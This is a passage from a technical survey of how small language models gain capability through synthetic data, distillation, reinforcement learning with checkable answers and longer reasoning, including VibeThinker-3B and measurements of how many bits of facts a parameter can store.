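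*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious assessment, based on over 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text, and generated textbooks alone gave a clearly higher loss on many subjects. Models larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably write better training text than a model of that size. This matters because a model that rewrites text can pass on its own knowledge, which would make the rewriting partly distillation.

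Synthetic text has become common in pre-training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion total parameters, pre-trained on 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model's training data, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public list of models pre-trained on synthetic text. The list also includes Monad, a model with 56 million parameters trained only on synthetic text.

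### TinyStories and the Phi series

Researchers at Microsoft have made the strongest claims that data quality matters more than parameter count. In *TinyStories* (2023), Eldan and Li used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories that a child of three or four could understand. To vary the stories, they required each one to include a few random words. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, learned to continue similar ones in fluent, mostly consistent English. GPT-2 and similar models with about 125 million parameters, trained on ordinary text, often became incoherent after a sentence or two.

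However, the small models had much less to learn. They needed only a small vocabulary, and no politicians' names, code or French. In the Chinchilla formula, narrower text lowers both E and the size penalty, so the experiment shows that fluent language takes few parameters, but not that a small model can know or do as much as a large one.

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to programming in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). They trained phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 6 billion tokens of code chosen for its educational value and 1 billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5, with several passes over the data. After further training on short exercises, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, more than several models ten times its size did.

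The paper also compares training data at a fixed size of 350 million parameters. A model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at about 12% on HumanEval, even after 200 billion tokens. A model of the same size reached almost 18% on the filtered code in fewer than half as many steps, and 20% when synthetic textbooks were added. More unfiltered code would probably not have closed the gap, so better data seems to have raised the highest score the small model could reach as well as the speed at which it improved.

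Critics objected that phi-1 had in effect trained for the test. Each of its training exercises describes a short function for the model to write, as HumanEval problems do, and training on them raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 29% to 51%. Schaeffer's *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* (2023) made the point with a parody about a million-parameter model with perfect scores. The phi-1 team had anticipated the objection and run two checks. It wrote 50 unusual new problems, on which phi-1 did about as well as the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder. It also removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem, more than 40% of the set, and retrained the model, which then scored lower on HumanEval but still above StarCoder.

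That is quite good evidence against copying, but the training text may still have covered the same narrow kind of task that the benchmark measured. Later Phi models also raised doubts, because several did worse on newly written school mathematics problems than on the standard set, though they still solved most of the new ones. For phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, Microsoft therefore reported results on mathematics contests held in November, after it had finished collecting the training data. Phi-4 did better on them than much larger models did. Microsoft also reported that models trained only on synthetic text did badly on tests of factual knowledge and made up more answers.

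### Whether larger models gain as much

Better text can save the same share of training tokens at every scale, even though it lowers the loss by less in larger training runs. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, cutting the data penalty by a fifth has the same effect as training on 84% more tokens, whatever the model's size. This lowers the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens by about 0.07, but Chinchilla's by only 0.015, because Chinchilla has less data penalty left to cut. The gain from this source is even smaller for a heavily over-trained small model, unless the text also lowers the size penalty, as the phi-1 comparison suggests it can.

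Measurements mostly show that the gains persist, at least up to about 8 billion parameters. In *DataComp-LM*, the datasets that were best for small models were usually also best for 7-billion-parameter models, and the *DoReMi* proportions carried over to a model almost 30 times as large as the one used to find them. Marosi and Antal found that ignoring most of the check positions delayed the skill by almost the same amount of loss in chess models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters. The models without this training even fell further behind as they improved. Marosi and Antal also cite Rathi and Radford (2026), who removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that this had more effect on the larger ones. So for narrow subjects, the choice of text matters at least as much in larger models.

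Hugging Face warns in *The Smol Training Playbook* that promising results from small experiments sometimes disappear at full scale. For example, a strict filter that works best when training on 100 billion tokens may leave too little text for training on 15 trillion. However, Fang and colleagues found in 2025 that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text could beat one pass over a collection ten times as large, provided the training settings were adjusted for the repetition. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of datasets at the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since each run would cost as much as training the model itself.

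Large models can use better text too. A developer with a good collection normally trains the whole model family on it, as DeepSeek did with V4, where the larger model still came out ahead. Data work lets a new small model overtake an old large one, but it closes the gap within a family only where the small model gets more of that work, or where the task is so narrow that the extra parameters add little.

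## Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning in small models

Post-training has produced some of the largest gains in small models without adding parameters. In November 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* that post-training raised the base model's score from 6.7% to 80.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students.

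Most gains of this kind come from distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the small model for its own correct answers. The resulting models usually also write much longer reasoning before they answer, which takes more compute with every use.

### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary pre-training, the target at each position is the single token that came next in the text. In distillation, a trained model called the teacher supplies the target, and a student learns to reproduce it. The most direct version has the student match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary:

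loss = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns a probability of 90% to "Canberra", 8% to "Sydney" and 2% to everything else, while the student assigns 60%, 30% and 10%. If "everything else" is treated as one token, the cross-entropy loss is 0.60, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.38 if the student matched the teacher. Ordinary training would only push the student towards "Canberra", whereas the teacher's probabilities also teach it that "Sydney" is a far more plausible mistake than "banana". Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit comes from this extra information and how much from the smoother, less noisy targets.

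Matching the teacher's probabilities requires access to them, and normally a shared vocabulary. A looser version needs only text. The teacher writes solutions to many problems, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. The drawback is that the student trains on the teacher's writing but later has to continue its own. If it makes an error in the third line of a proof, it has to continue from that error, which the teacher's solutions rarely contain.

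On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own attempts and using the teacher's probabilities to grade every token. A 10,000-token attempt then provides 10,000 small pieces of feedback, including feedback at the places where the student tends to go wrong.

Alibaba's Qwen team trained the six smaller models in its 2025 series, which range from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, in two stages. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), these models first trained on answers written by teacher models. They then wrote their own answers and learned to match the token probabilities of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. The team later used the same procedure for small models that also read images (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

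### When a teacher helps and when a stronger one hurts

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured what distillation adds to pre-training. Their students and teachers had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. Their losses on real text fit a formula that has this shape:

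L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and N and D are the student's parameters and training tokens. The second term measures how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher. Its factor g grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

A better teacher can therefore make its student better or worse, because the teacher's loss is lower but the student may end further above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one teacher has a loss of 2.2 and its student ends 0.2 above it, at 2.4. With a second teacher, whose loss is 2.0, the same student ends 0.45 above it, at 2.45. Researchers call it the capacity gap when a stronger teacher produces a worse student like this, and Busbridge and colleagues observed it in their runs.

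In the formula, the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training produce equally good students if their losses are the same. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the student's size alone determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues see such a rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has the best balance of parameters and data for its compute. Some students in their experiments ended with a lower loss than their teachers.

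With few training tokens, a student with a suitable teacher reaches a lower loss than a model of the same size trained on the text alone. Ordinary training catches up as the number of tokens grows, although this takes more tokens for larger students. With enough data or compute, distillation cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training. Distillation in pre-training therefore helps a model approach the lowest loss its size allows more quickly, but does not change that limit.

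The compute used for distillation also includes the teacher's. By the usual estimate, training a 3-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Processing the same tokens with a 30-billion-parameter teacher to obtain its probabilities adds 6 × 10²² FLOP, and training that teacher on 600 billion tokens adds another 10.8 × 10²² FLOP. With the same total compute, the developer could have trained the small model without a teacher on about 10 trillion tokens.

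In the fits by Busbridge and colleagues, ordinary training always gave a lower loss than distillation when a developer had to train a teacher for just one student. Distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists, will teach many students, or will also serve customers. For a developer who must both train and run the teacher, one only slightly larger than the student works best, because running a very large teacher over all the student's training text takes too much compute.

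These results concern average loss on web text. They don't show how much a student can gain from a teacher's worked solutions in post-training, where the aim is to do well on a narrower range of tasks.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A model can learn without a teacher if a program can check its answers. The model attempts a problem, and the program compares its final number with the known solution or runs its code against tests. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Training then makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely.

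The most common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each problem several times and scores every attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't show which line of a failed solution contained the mistake.

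If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) points out that the problems a model most needs to learn from therefore contribute nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Problems that the model always solves also contribute nothing, and developers often remove both kinds before training.

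Reinforcement learning is harder with small models, because a weak base model fails every attempt at more of the problems. Training it on a teacher's solutions first can help it solve some of them, which gives reinforcement learning correct solutions to reward.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning on the same student

DeepSeek made the best-known comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its first large reasoning model. Reinforcement learning without any worked solutions raised the AIME 2024 score of the company's 671-billion-parameter base model from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then trained much smaller Qwen and Llama models on solutions from the finished R1 model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that these distilled models did better than a small model trained directly with the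 same reinforcement learning. The 32- and 70-billion-parameter distilled models also did better than OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and programming tasks.

Newer experiments have mostly had similar results. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports tests with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had just been trained with reinforcement learning on the task. With the paper's own variant of on-policy distillation, the student's AIME 2024 score rose from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates. With reinforcement learning alone, the same student reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240.

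Comparing by number of updates favors distillation, though. The 8-billion-parameter teacher must process every token the student generates, which roughly doubles the arithmetic per update, and training the teacher beforehand took further compute. The distilled student still ended higher within the updates shown, but a comparison by total compute would be much closer.

Distillation can also be unstable. In the same paper, ordinary on-policy distillation of a 0.6-billion-parameter student on logic puzzles collapsed halfway through training. The student recovered but stayed below its teacher's score of 64.5%, which a student trained with the new variant exceeded.

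### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A base model may already solve a problem occasionally. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The following invented example uses two problems to show how this measure can change a comparison.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
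| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as likely as the base model to be right on a single attempt, but the base model solves twice as many problems when given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training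 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

They concluded that current methods make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and don't teach it new ones. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. This would explain why distillation did so well in DeepSeek's comparison.

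One objection is that a model with 256 attempts may guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore introduces a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which evaluates the reasoning as well as the answer, and argues that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. But guessing can't explain everything Yue and colleagues saw. They read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it solved, and 24 of the problems had at least one sound solution. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck.

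Other evidence also suggests that models have much of the ability before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on one or a few problems can significantly improve a model's mathematics, and a single problem can hardly teach it much that is new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In the same study, much of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format, but 2,000 further training steps modestly improved reasoning, from 30% to 41%.

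The reply associated with ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, is that earlier training runs were too short. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model solves.

Another possibility is that researchers were testing models on material the models already knew too well. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed the uncertainty about pre-training by generating all the data themselves. They trained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning to train them on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

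On problems of familiar length, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues had found. When the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the base model had seen, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points on the longer problems. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, helped less.

The base model also needed to have seen the setting of the problems during pre-training. When the word problems moved to a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed if that setting had made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, but succeeded at 1%, even on the longest problems. Reinforcement learning could thus combine skills the model already had into longer solutions, but not supply missing ones.

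These were tiny models on artificial tasks. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a more ordinary model, with a billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during pre-training. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1, the share of school mathematics problems solved at the first attempt, from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs at this stage failed to improve at all. It also raised pass@32, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32 only when they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions.

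They conclude that fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, narrows what a model can do. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics tests. Those base models had seen far more text, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. Yue and colleagues also allowed well over 32 attempts per problem, and a model trained with reinforcement learning that is still ahead of its base model at 32 attempts might fall behind with more.

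To test the effect of size, Bansal and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens. It did better than the 1-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pre-training increased its gain substantially. How much a small model gains from reinforcement learning seems to depend more on its pre-training data than on its size.

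A few solutions from a teacher can also extend the range of problems a small model can solve. Cai and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 256 times to find those at or just past its limit, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher on average than for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter base models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher's solutions lowered it by half a point.

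### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A transformer does the same amount of computation for every token, so a small model that has to answer immediately can do only a little. If it writes out its reasoning first, each token adds another pass through the network, and the model can refer back to intermediate results in the text. A small model can therefore make up for having fewer parameters by generating more tokens.

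Longer reasoning also lets a model check its work. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without checks, it completes only 37% of such solutions. If it rereads its work and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step and it completes 90%. A larger model might reach the same result by making fewer mistakes initially.

The other way to spend more compute on an answer is to make several attempts in parallel and choose among them. If the task comes with tests, a program can choose by running them. Otherwise, the simplest method is to take the most common answer. This kind of voting makes a model more consistent, whether it is usually right or usually wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time and its wrong attempts all give the same answer, a vote among 25 independent attempts is right about 85% of the time. If the model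 is right only 40% of the time, the vote's accuracy falls to about 15%. Voting raised the AIME 2024 score from 71.0% to 86.7% for the large model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

In 2024 Snell and colleagues found that, on problems a small model could sometimes solve, extra compute at the time of answering could take it past a model 14 times as large when both used the same total compute. On the hardest problems, using the compute for a larger model or longer pre-training worked better. The experiments predate the current generation of reasoning models, but later work supports the conclusion that more attempts help only when the small model has some chance of success.

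Generating more tokens can help a model multiply two large numbers step by step, but it helps little when the model lacks a fact it can't derive, such as the birthplace of a minor politician. A long chain of reasoning may then only make a wrong guess look more convincing.

Comparisons by parameter count alone leave out how many tokens each model writes, and longer reasoning can cancel the computation a small model saves. Generating a token takes roughly 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters, so a 3-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens uses about as much computation as a 30-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000, or 6 × 10¹³ FLOP. The small model still needs only a tenth of the memory for its parameters, which may determine whether it can run on a laptop. But the user probably waits longer, because a model writes one token after another and attention takes more computation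 as the text grows.

### VibeThinker-3B

In June 2026 the Sina Weibo team combined all of these methods in a model with 3 billion parameters (Xu, Liu and colleagues, *VibeThinker-3B*, 2026). They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an existing base model for programming, and changed only its post-training.

The VibeThinker team first had stronger models write several solutions to each problem, and kept the solutions that passed checks on the answer or the code. They trained VibeThinker on all the remaining solutions, which covered mathematics, programming, science, conversation and instructions. They then trained it on a harder subset, made up of solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that the earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model failed at least 75% of the time. From the copies saved during training, they picked those that produced the most varied correct solutions in each subject and averaged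 their parameters. This was meant to give reinforcement learning a wide choice of solutions to reinforce.

The model then went through reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and science, in that order, with most weight on problems it solved about half the time. An additional stage in mathematics gave shorter correct solutions a higher reward than longer ones, which reduces the number of tokens the model needs. The team then collected correct solutions from the three stages and trained a single model on them. This self-distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of its earlier versions, combined the separately trained skills. A last round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions.

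The table shows some of the results as percentages. AIME26 is the 2026 AIME contest, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench are programming tests.

| | Parameters | AIME26 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
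| VibeThinker-3B, 32 attempts | 3 billion | 97.1 | 80.6 | – | – | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 90.2 | 61.9 | 61.0 | – | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |

The model matches DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME26, although DeepSeek V3.2 has over 200 times as many total parameters and about 12 times as many active ones. On IMO-AnswerBench the model is less than 2 points behind, or about eight problems. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, and several models now solve nearly all of them, so it no longer separates the best models well.

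The row with 32 attempts uses a weighted vote instead of a simple one. For each attempt, the model picks out five claims on which the solution depends and tries to refute them. The attempt's weight is the share of claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so an attempt with one refuted claim counts about a third as much as an attempt with none. The answer with the greatest total weight wins.

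This takes VibeThinker past DeepSeek V3.2 on IMO-AnswerBench, but it requires a lot of compute. Thirty-two attempts with 3 billion parameters use as much compute per token as one attempt with 96 billion, and DeepSeek V3.2 has 37 billion active parameters. If the solutions were equally long, VibeThinker's 32 attempts would use about 2.6 times as much compute as one attempt by DeepSeek V3.2, and checking claims would add to that. A single VibeThinker attempt would use about a twelfth as much compute as one by DeepSeek V3.2.

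The team also tested the model on LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Of its 128 submissions, 123 (96.1%) passed all the hidden tests, compared with 122 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. GLM-5 had only 98 passes, although it beats VibeThinker's single-attempt score on every test in the table. These results are better evidence than an old benchmark, because the problems were new when the report came out. But the 128 submissions were four attempts at each of only 32 problems, so small differences between models mean little.

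All the VibeThinker scores come from its developers. They took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards where available, so the test conditions were not identical. They also removed training examples that shared phrases with the tests, but this wouldn't catch a reworded problem.

### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, VibeThinker scores 70.2%, which is 12 points below DeepSeek V3.2 and 16 below GLM-5. Even 32 attempts raise its score by less than 3 points. Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that mathematics and programming rest on a compact set of procedures for searching, respecting constraints, finding errors and combining steps, which a small network can hold and reuse for any problem. Knowledge, in their account, consists of many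 separate facts, so the capacity needed to store it grows in proportion to the number of facts.

The hypothesis is plausible and fits the earlier case of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, which beat a much larger model at following unusual instructions but recalled far fewer facts. But the VibeThinker results support it less than they seem to. GPQA questions require reasoning as well as facts, and the scores in the table don't follow size closely. Compared with VibeThinker, Qwen3.5-4B scores 6 points higher with a third more parameters, while GPT-OSS-20B scores barely higher with almost seven times as many. VibeThinker's deficit may come partly from its base model, which was built for programming, and its post-training, which concentrated on mathematics and code.

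Small models don't seem to fully match large ones in reasoning either. On OJBench, where a program checks every answer, VibeThinker is 10 points behind DeepSeek V3.2 and 16 behind GLM-5, about the same as its gaps on GPQA. Harder programming problems may require knowledge of more algorithms, or something else that large models do better.

A proper test would apply the same post-training to models of several sizes and compare how fast their reasoning and knowledge scores rise with size. The team's two models don't allow this comparison because the larger one, with 3 billion parameters, also had a better training procedure.

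### How much the small model owes to a larger one

Xu and colleagues report that VibeThinker-1.5B cost $7,800 to train. It beat the original DeepSeek-R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters, on three mathematics contests: 80.3% against 79.8% on AIME 2024, 74.4% against 70.0% on AIME 2025, and 50.4% against 41.7% on HMMT 2025. DeepSeek's update of R1, released a few months after the original, scored 87.5% on AIME 2025. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is considerably behind larger models in general knowledge.

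The $7,800 can only cover the last stage of training. Other people had already paid for the base model and for the larger models whose solutions the small model learned from. Most results in this area also depend on larger models. Qwen's small models learned from models with 32 and 235 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's from one with 671 billion. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learn from a teacher with 30 billion. VibeThinker-3B drew on "strong teacher models" that its makers don't identify further.

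Needing a larger teacher is hardly a problem for someone who wants a good small model today, since capable teachers exist and many are free to download. But it matters a great deal for the claim that size has become unnecessary. These experiments show that a small network can learn an ability from material a larger one produced, which leaves open whether developers could have found the same ability by training only small networks. Bansal and colleagues came closest to testing that, and their billion-parameter model did improve without a teacher, but much less.

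### Models trained for a single kind of puzzle

A model can be far smaller still if it only has to do one kind of task. ARC-AGI is a test made up of puzzles. Each puzzle illustrates a rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the harder second version. Most large language models of the time scored lower, though larger models have since overtaken it.

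The network has only two layers. It starts with a draft of the answer grid and runs the same layers repeatedly, revising the draft and a set of working notes each time. This repetition replaces depth, much as written reasoning does in a language model, and adds computation without adding parameters.

The network learned without a teacher model, from roughly a thousand puzzles and many altered copies with the colours swapped or the grids rotated. Its training data also included the example pairs, but not the answers, from the puzzles it was later tested on. It can't read a sentence or take on a different kind of task without new training. A language model that solves the same puzzles has to store language, facts and many other skills in the same parameters. The comparison therefore shows how few parameters one narrow skill can take, but is little evidence of how small a general model could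 be.

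## How much knowledge a parameter can store

A small network can learn to solve a whole class of puzzles because one procedure covers all of them. But a model has to store unrelated facts separately, because the date one university opened doesn't help predict when another did. The facts a model stores therefore set a lower bound on its size that better data or training can't remove.

### Why facts take up space

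A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, and a choice among V equally likely values takes log₂ V bits. For example, a university that opened between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible founding years. Storing the right one takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512.

Suppose a model has to know n such facts, each with V possible values. There are Vⁿ possible sets of answers. The same parameters always give the same answers, so a model that could learn any of these sets needs a different parameter setting for each. With N parameters of b bits each, it has at most 2^(bN) settings, which gives

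b × N ≥ n × log₂ V

The bound applies only to facts that can't be derived from anything else the model stores. A multiplication table of any length takes few bits, because a short rule generates it. Many real facts are partly predictable. More universities date from the twentieth century than from the sixteenth, for example, so some founding years are likelier than others, and storing one takes somewhat less than 9 bits on average.

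The formula allows up to 16 bits of facts per 16-bit parameter. Training may not reach that limit, so researchers have to measure how much trained models store.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used short biographies of invented people to measure how much knowledge a parameter can store, because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a real text contains. A program picked each person's attributes at random and wrote them into a biography.

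| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The names add a few more bits per person, since the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model had stored by looking only at its loss on the words that state a fact. A model that has stored nothing about a person's birth city gives the right city a probability of 1 in 200, which leaves 7.64 bits of uncertainty. If a model gives the right city a probability of 50%, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has stored 6.64 bits.

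Researchers trained GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million biographies. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The depth and width of the network hardly mattered. At this rate, 100 million parameters can hold nearly 4 million biographies.

The models could also use most of what they had stored. After further training on questions and answers about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. This worked because the biographies stated each fact in many wordings. When each person had just one biography, the models could recite it but could answer hardly any questions about it.

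Less favourable conditions lowered the capacity, in some cases drastically.

| Condition | Bits of facts per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| The same, then rounded to 8 bits per parameter | 2 |
| The same, then rounded to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, 32 experts per layer, counting all parameters | about 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, with seven eighths of the text about other people | as little as 0.05 |

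The mixture-of-experts models used 8.8% of their parameters for each token, but stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than dense models with the same total number of parameters. Experts that are idle for one token evidently store facts used for other tokens.

The last row of the table shows the effect of what Allen-Zhu and Li call junk data. The extra text described 100 million other people, each so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them, but it still disrupted the learning of the useful facts. With junk and 1,000 exposures to the useful facts, the models stored about three quarters as much as they had with 100 exposures and no junk. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Extra text that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm. The harm from junk data is another reason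 to filter pre-training text, since filtering can increase the number of facts that a model of fixed size learns.

Quantisation (storing each parameter in fewer bits) can reduce a model's capacity for facts proportionally more than its memory use. One gigabyte holds a billion parameters at 8 bits each, which can store 2 billion bits of facts. At 4 bits each, it holds 2 billion parameters, but these store only 1.4 billion bits. The smaller model at 8 bits would therefore make better use of memory for recalling facts. But Allen-Zhu and Li quantised their models after training, using one standard software package, and suggest that a model trained for 4-bit storage, as DeepSeek-V4 partly was, may lose less.

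### Random strings and a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens rather than on facts, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each string 704, and the strings contain no pattern that could help a model predict them.

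A model that predicts a string well can be used to compress it. If the model gives a token probability p, encoding that token takes log₂(1/p) bits. Morris and colleagues treat the bits saved, out of the original 704 per string, as memorised. As they trained a model on more strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings.

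Using 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83. Most of the extra precision stored nothing.

Morris and colleagues call their estimate slightly larger than the earlier one, which they say came from quantisation. In fact, Allen-Zhu and Li computed it from 16-bit models and quantised them afterwards. There are better explanations for the difference:

- The random-string figure includes every token, while the biography figure includes only the facts and names. The biography models also had to learn English sentences, which took up parameters without adding to the count.
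- A model can memorise a random string in one fixed order. It has to produce a birth date from a name, whatever the wording and whichever facts come first.
- The random-string models trained for a million updates on 2,048 strings each. In a set of 100,000 strings, each string would appear about 20,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for the facts in the biographies.

Neither paper separates these effects. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is more relevant for estimating how many facts a model can hold, because the biographies are much closer to real knowledge.

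The result can also be much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the random-data approach to a task with random labels and finds only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how it fits the line. The constant depends on the task, but within each of these experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to N. Theory gives some reason to expect this proportionality. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies a single square matrix of width d that must link p inputs to the right outputs. It measures the load on the matrix by p log p / d². With about p possible outputs, p log p is proportional to the number of bits in the links, and d² is the number of parameters.

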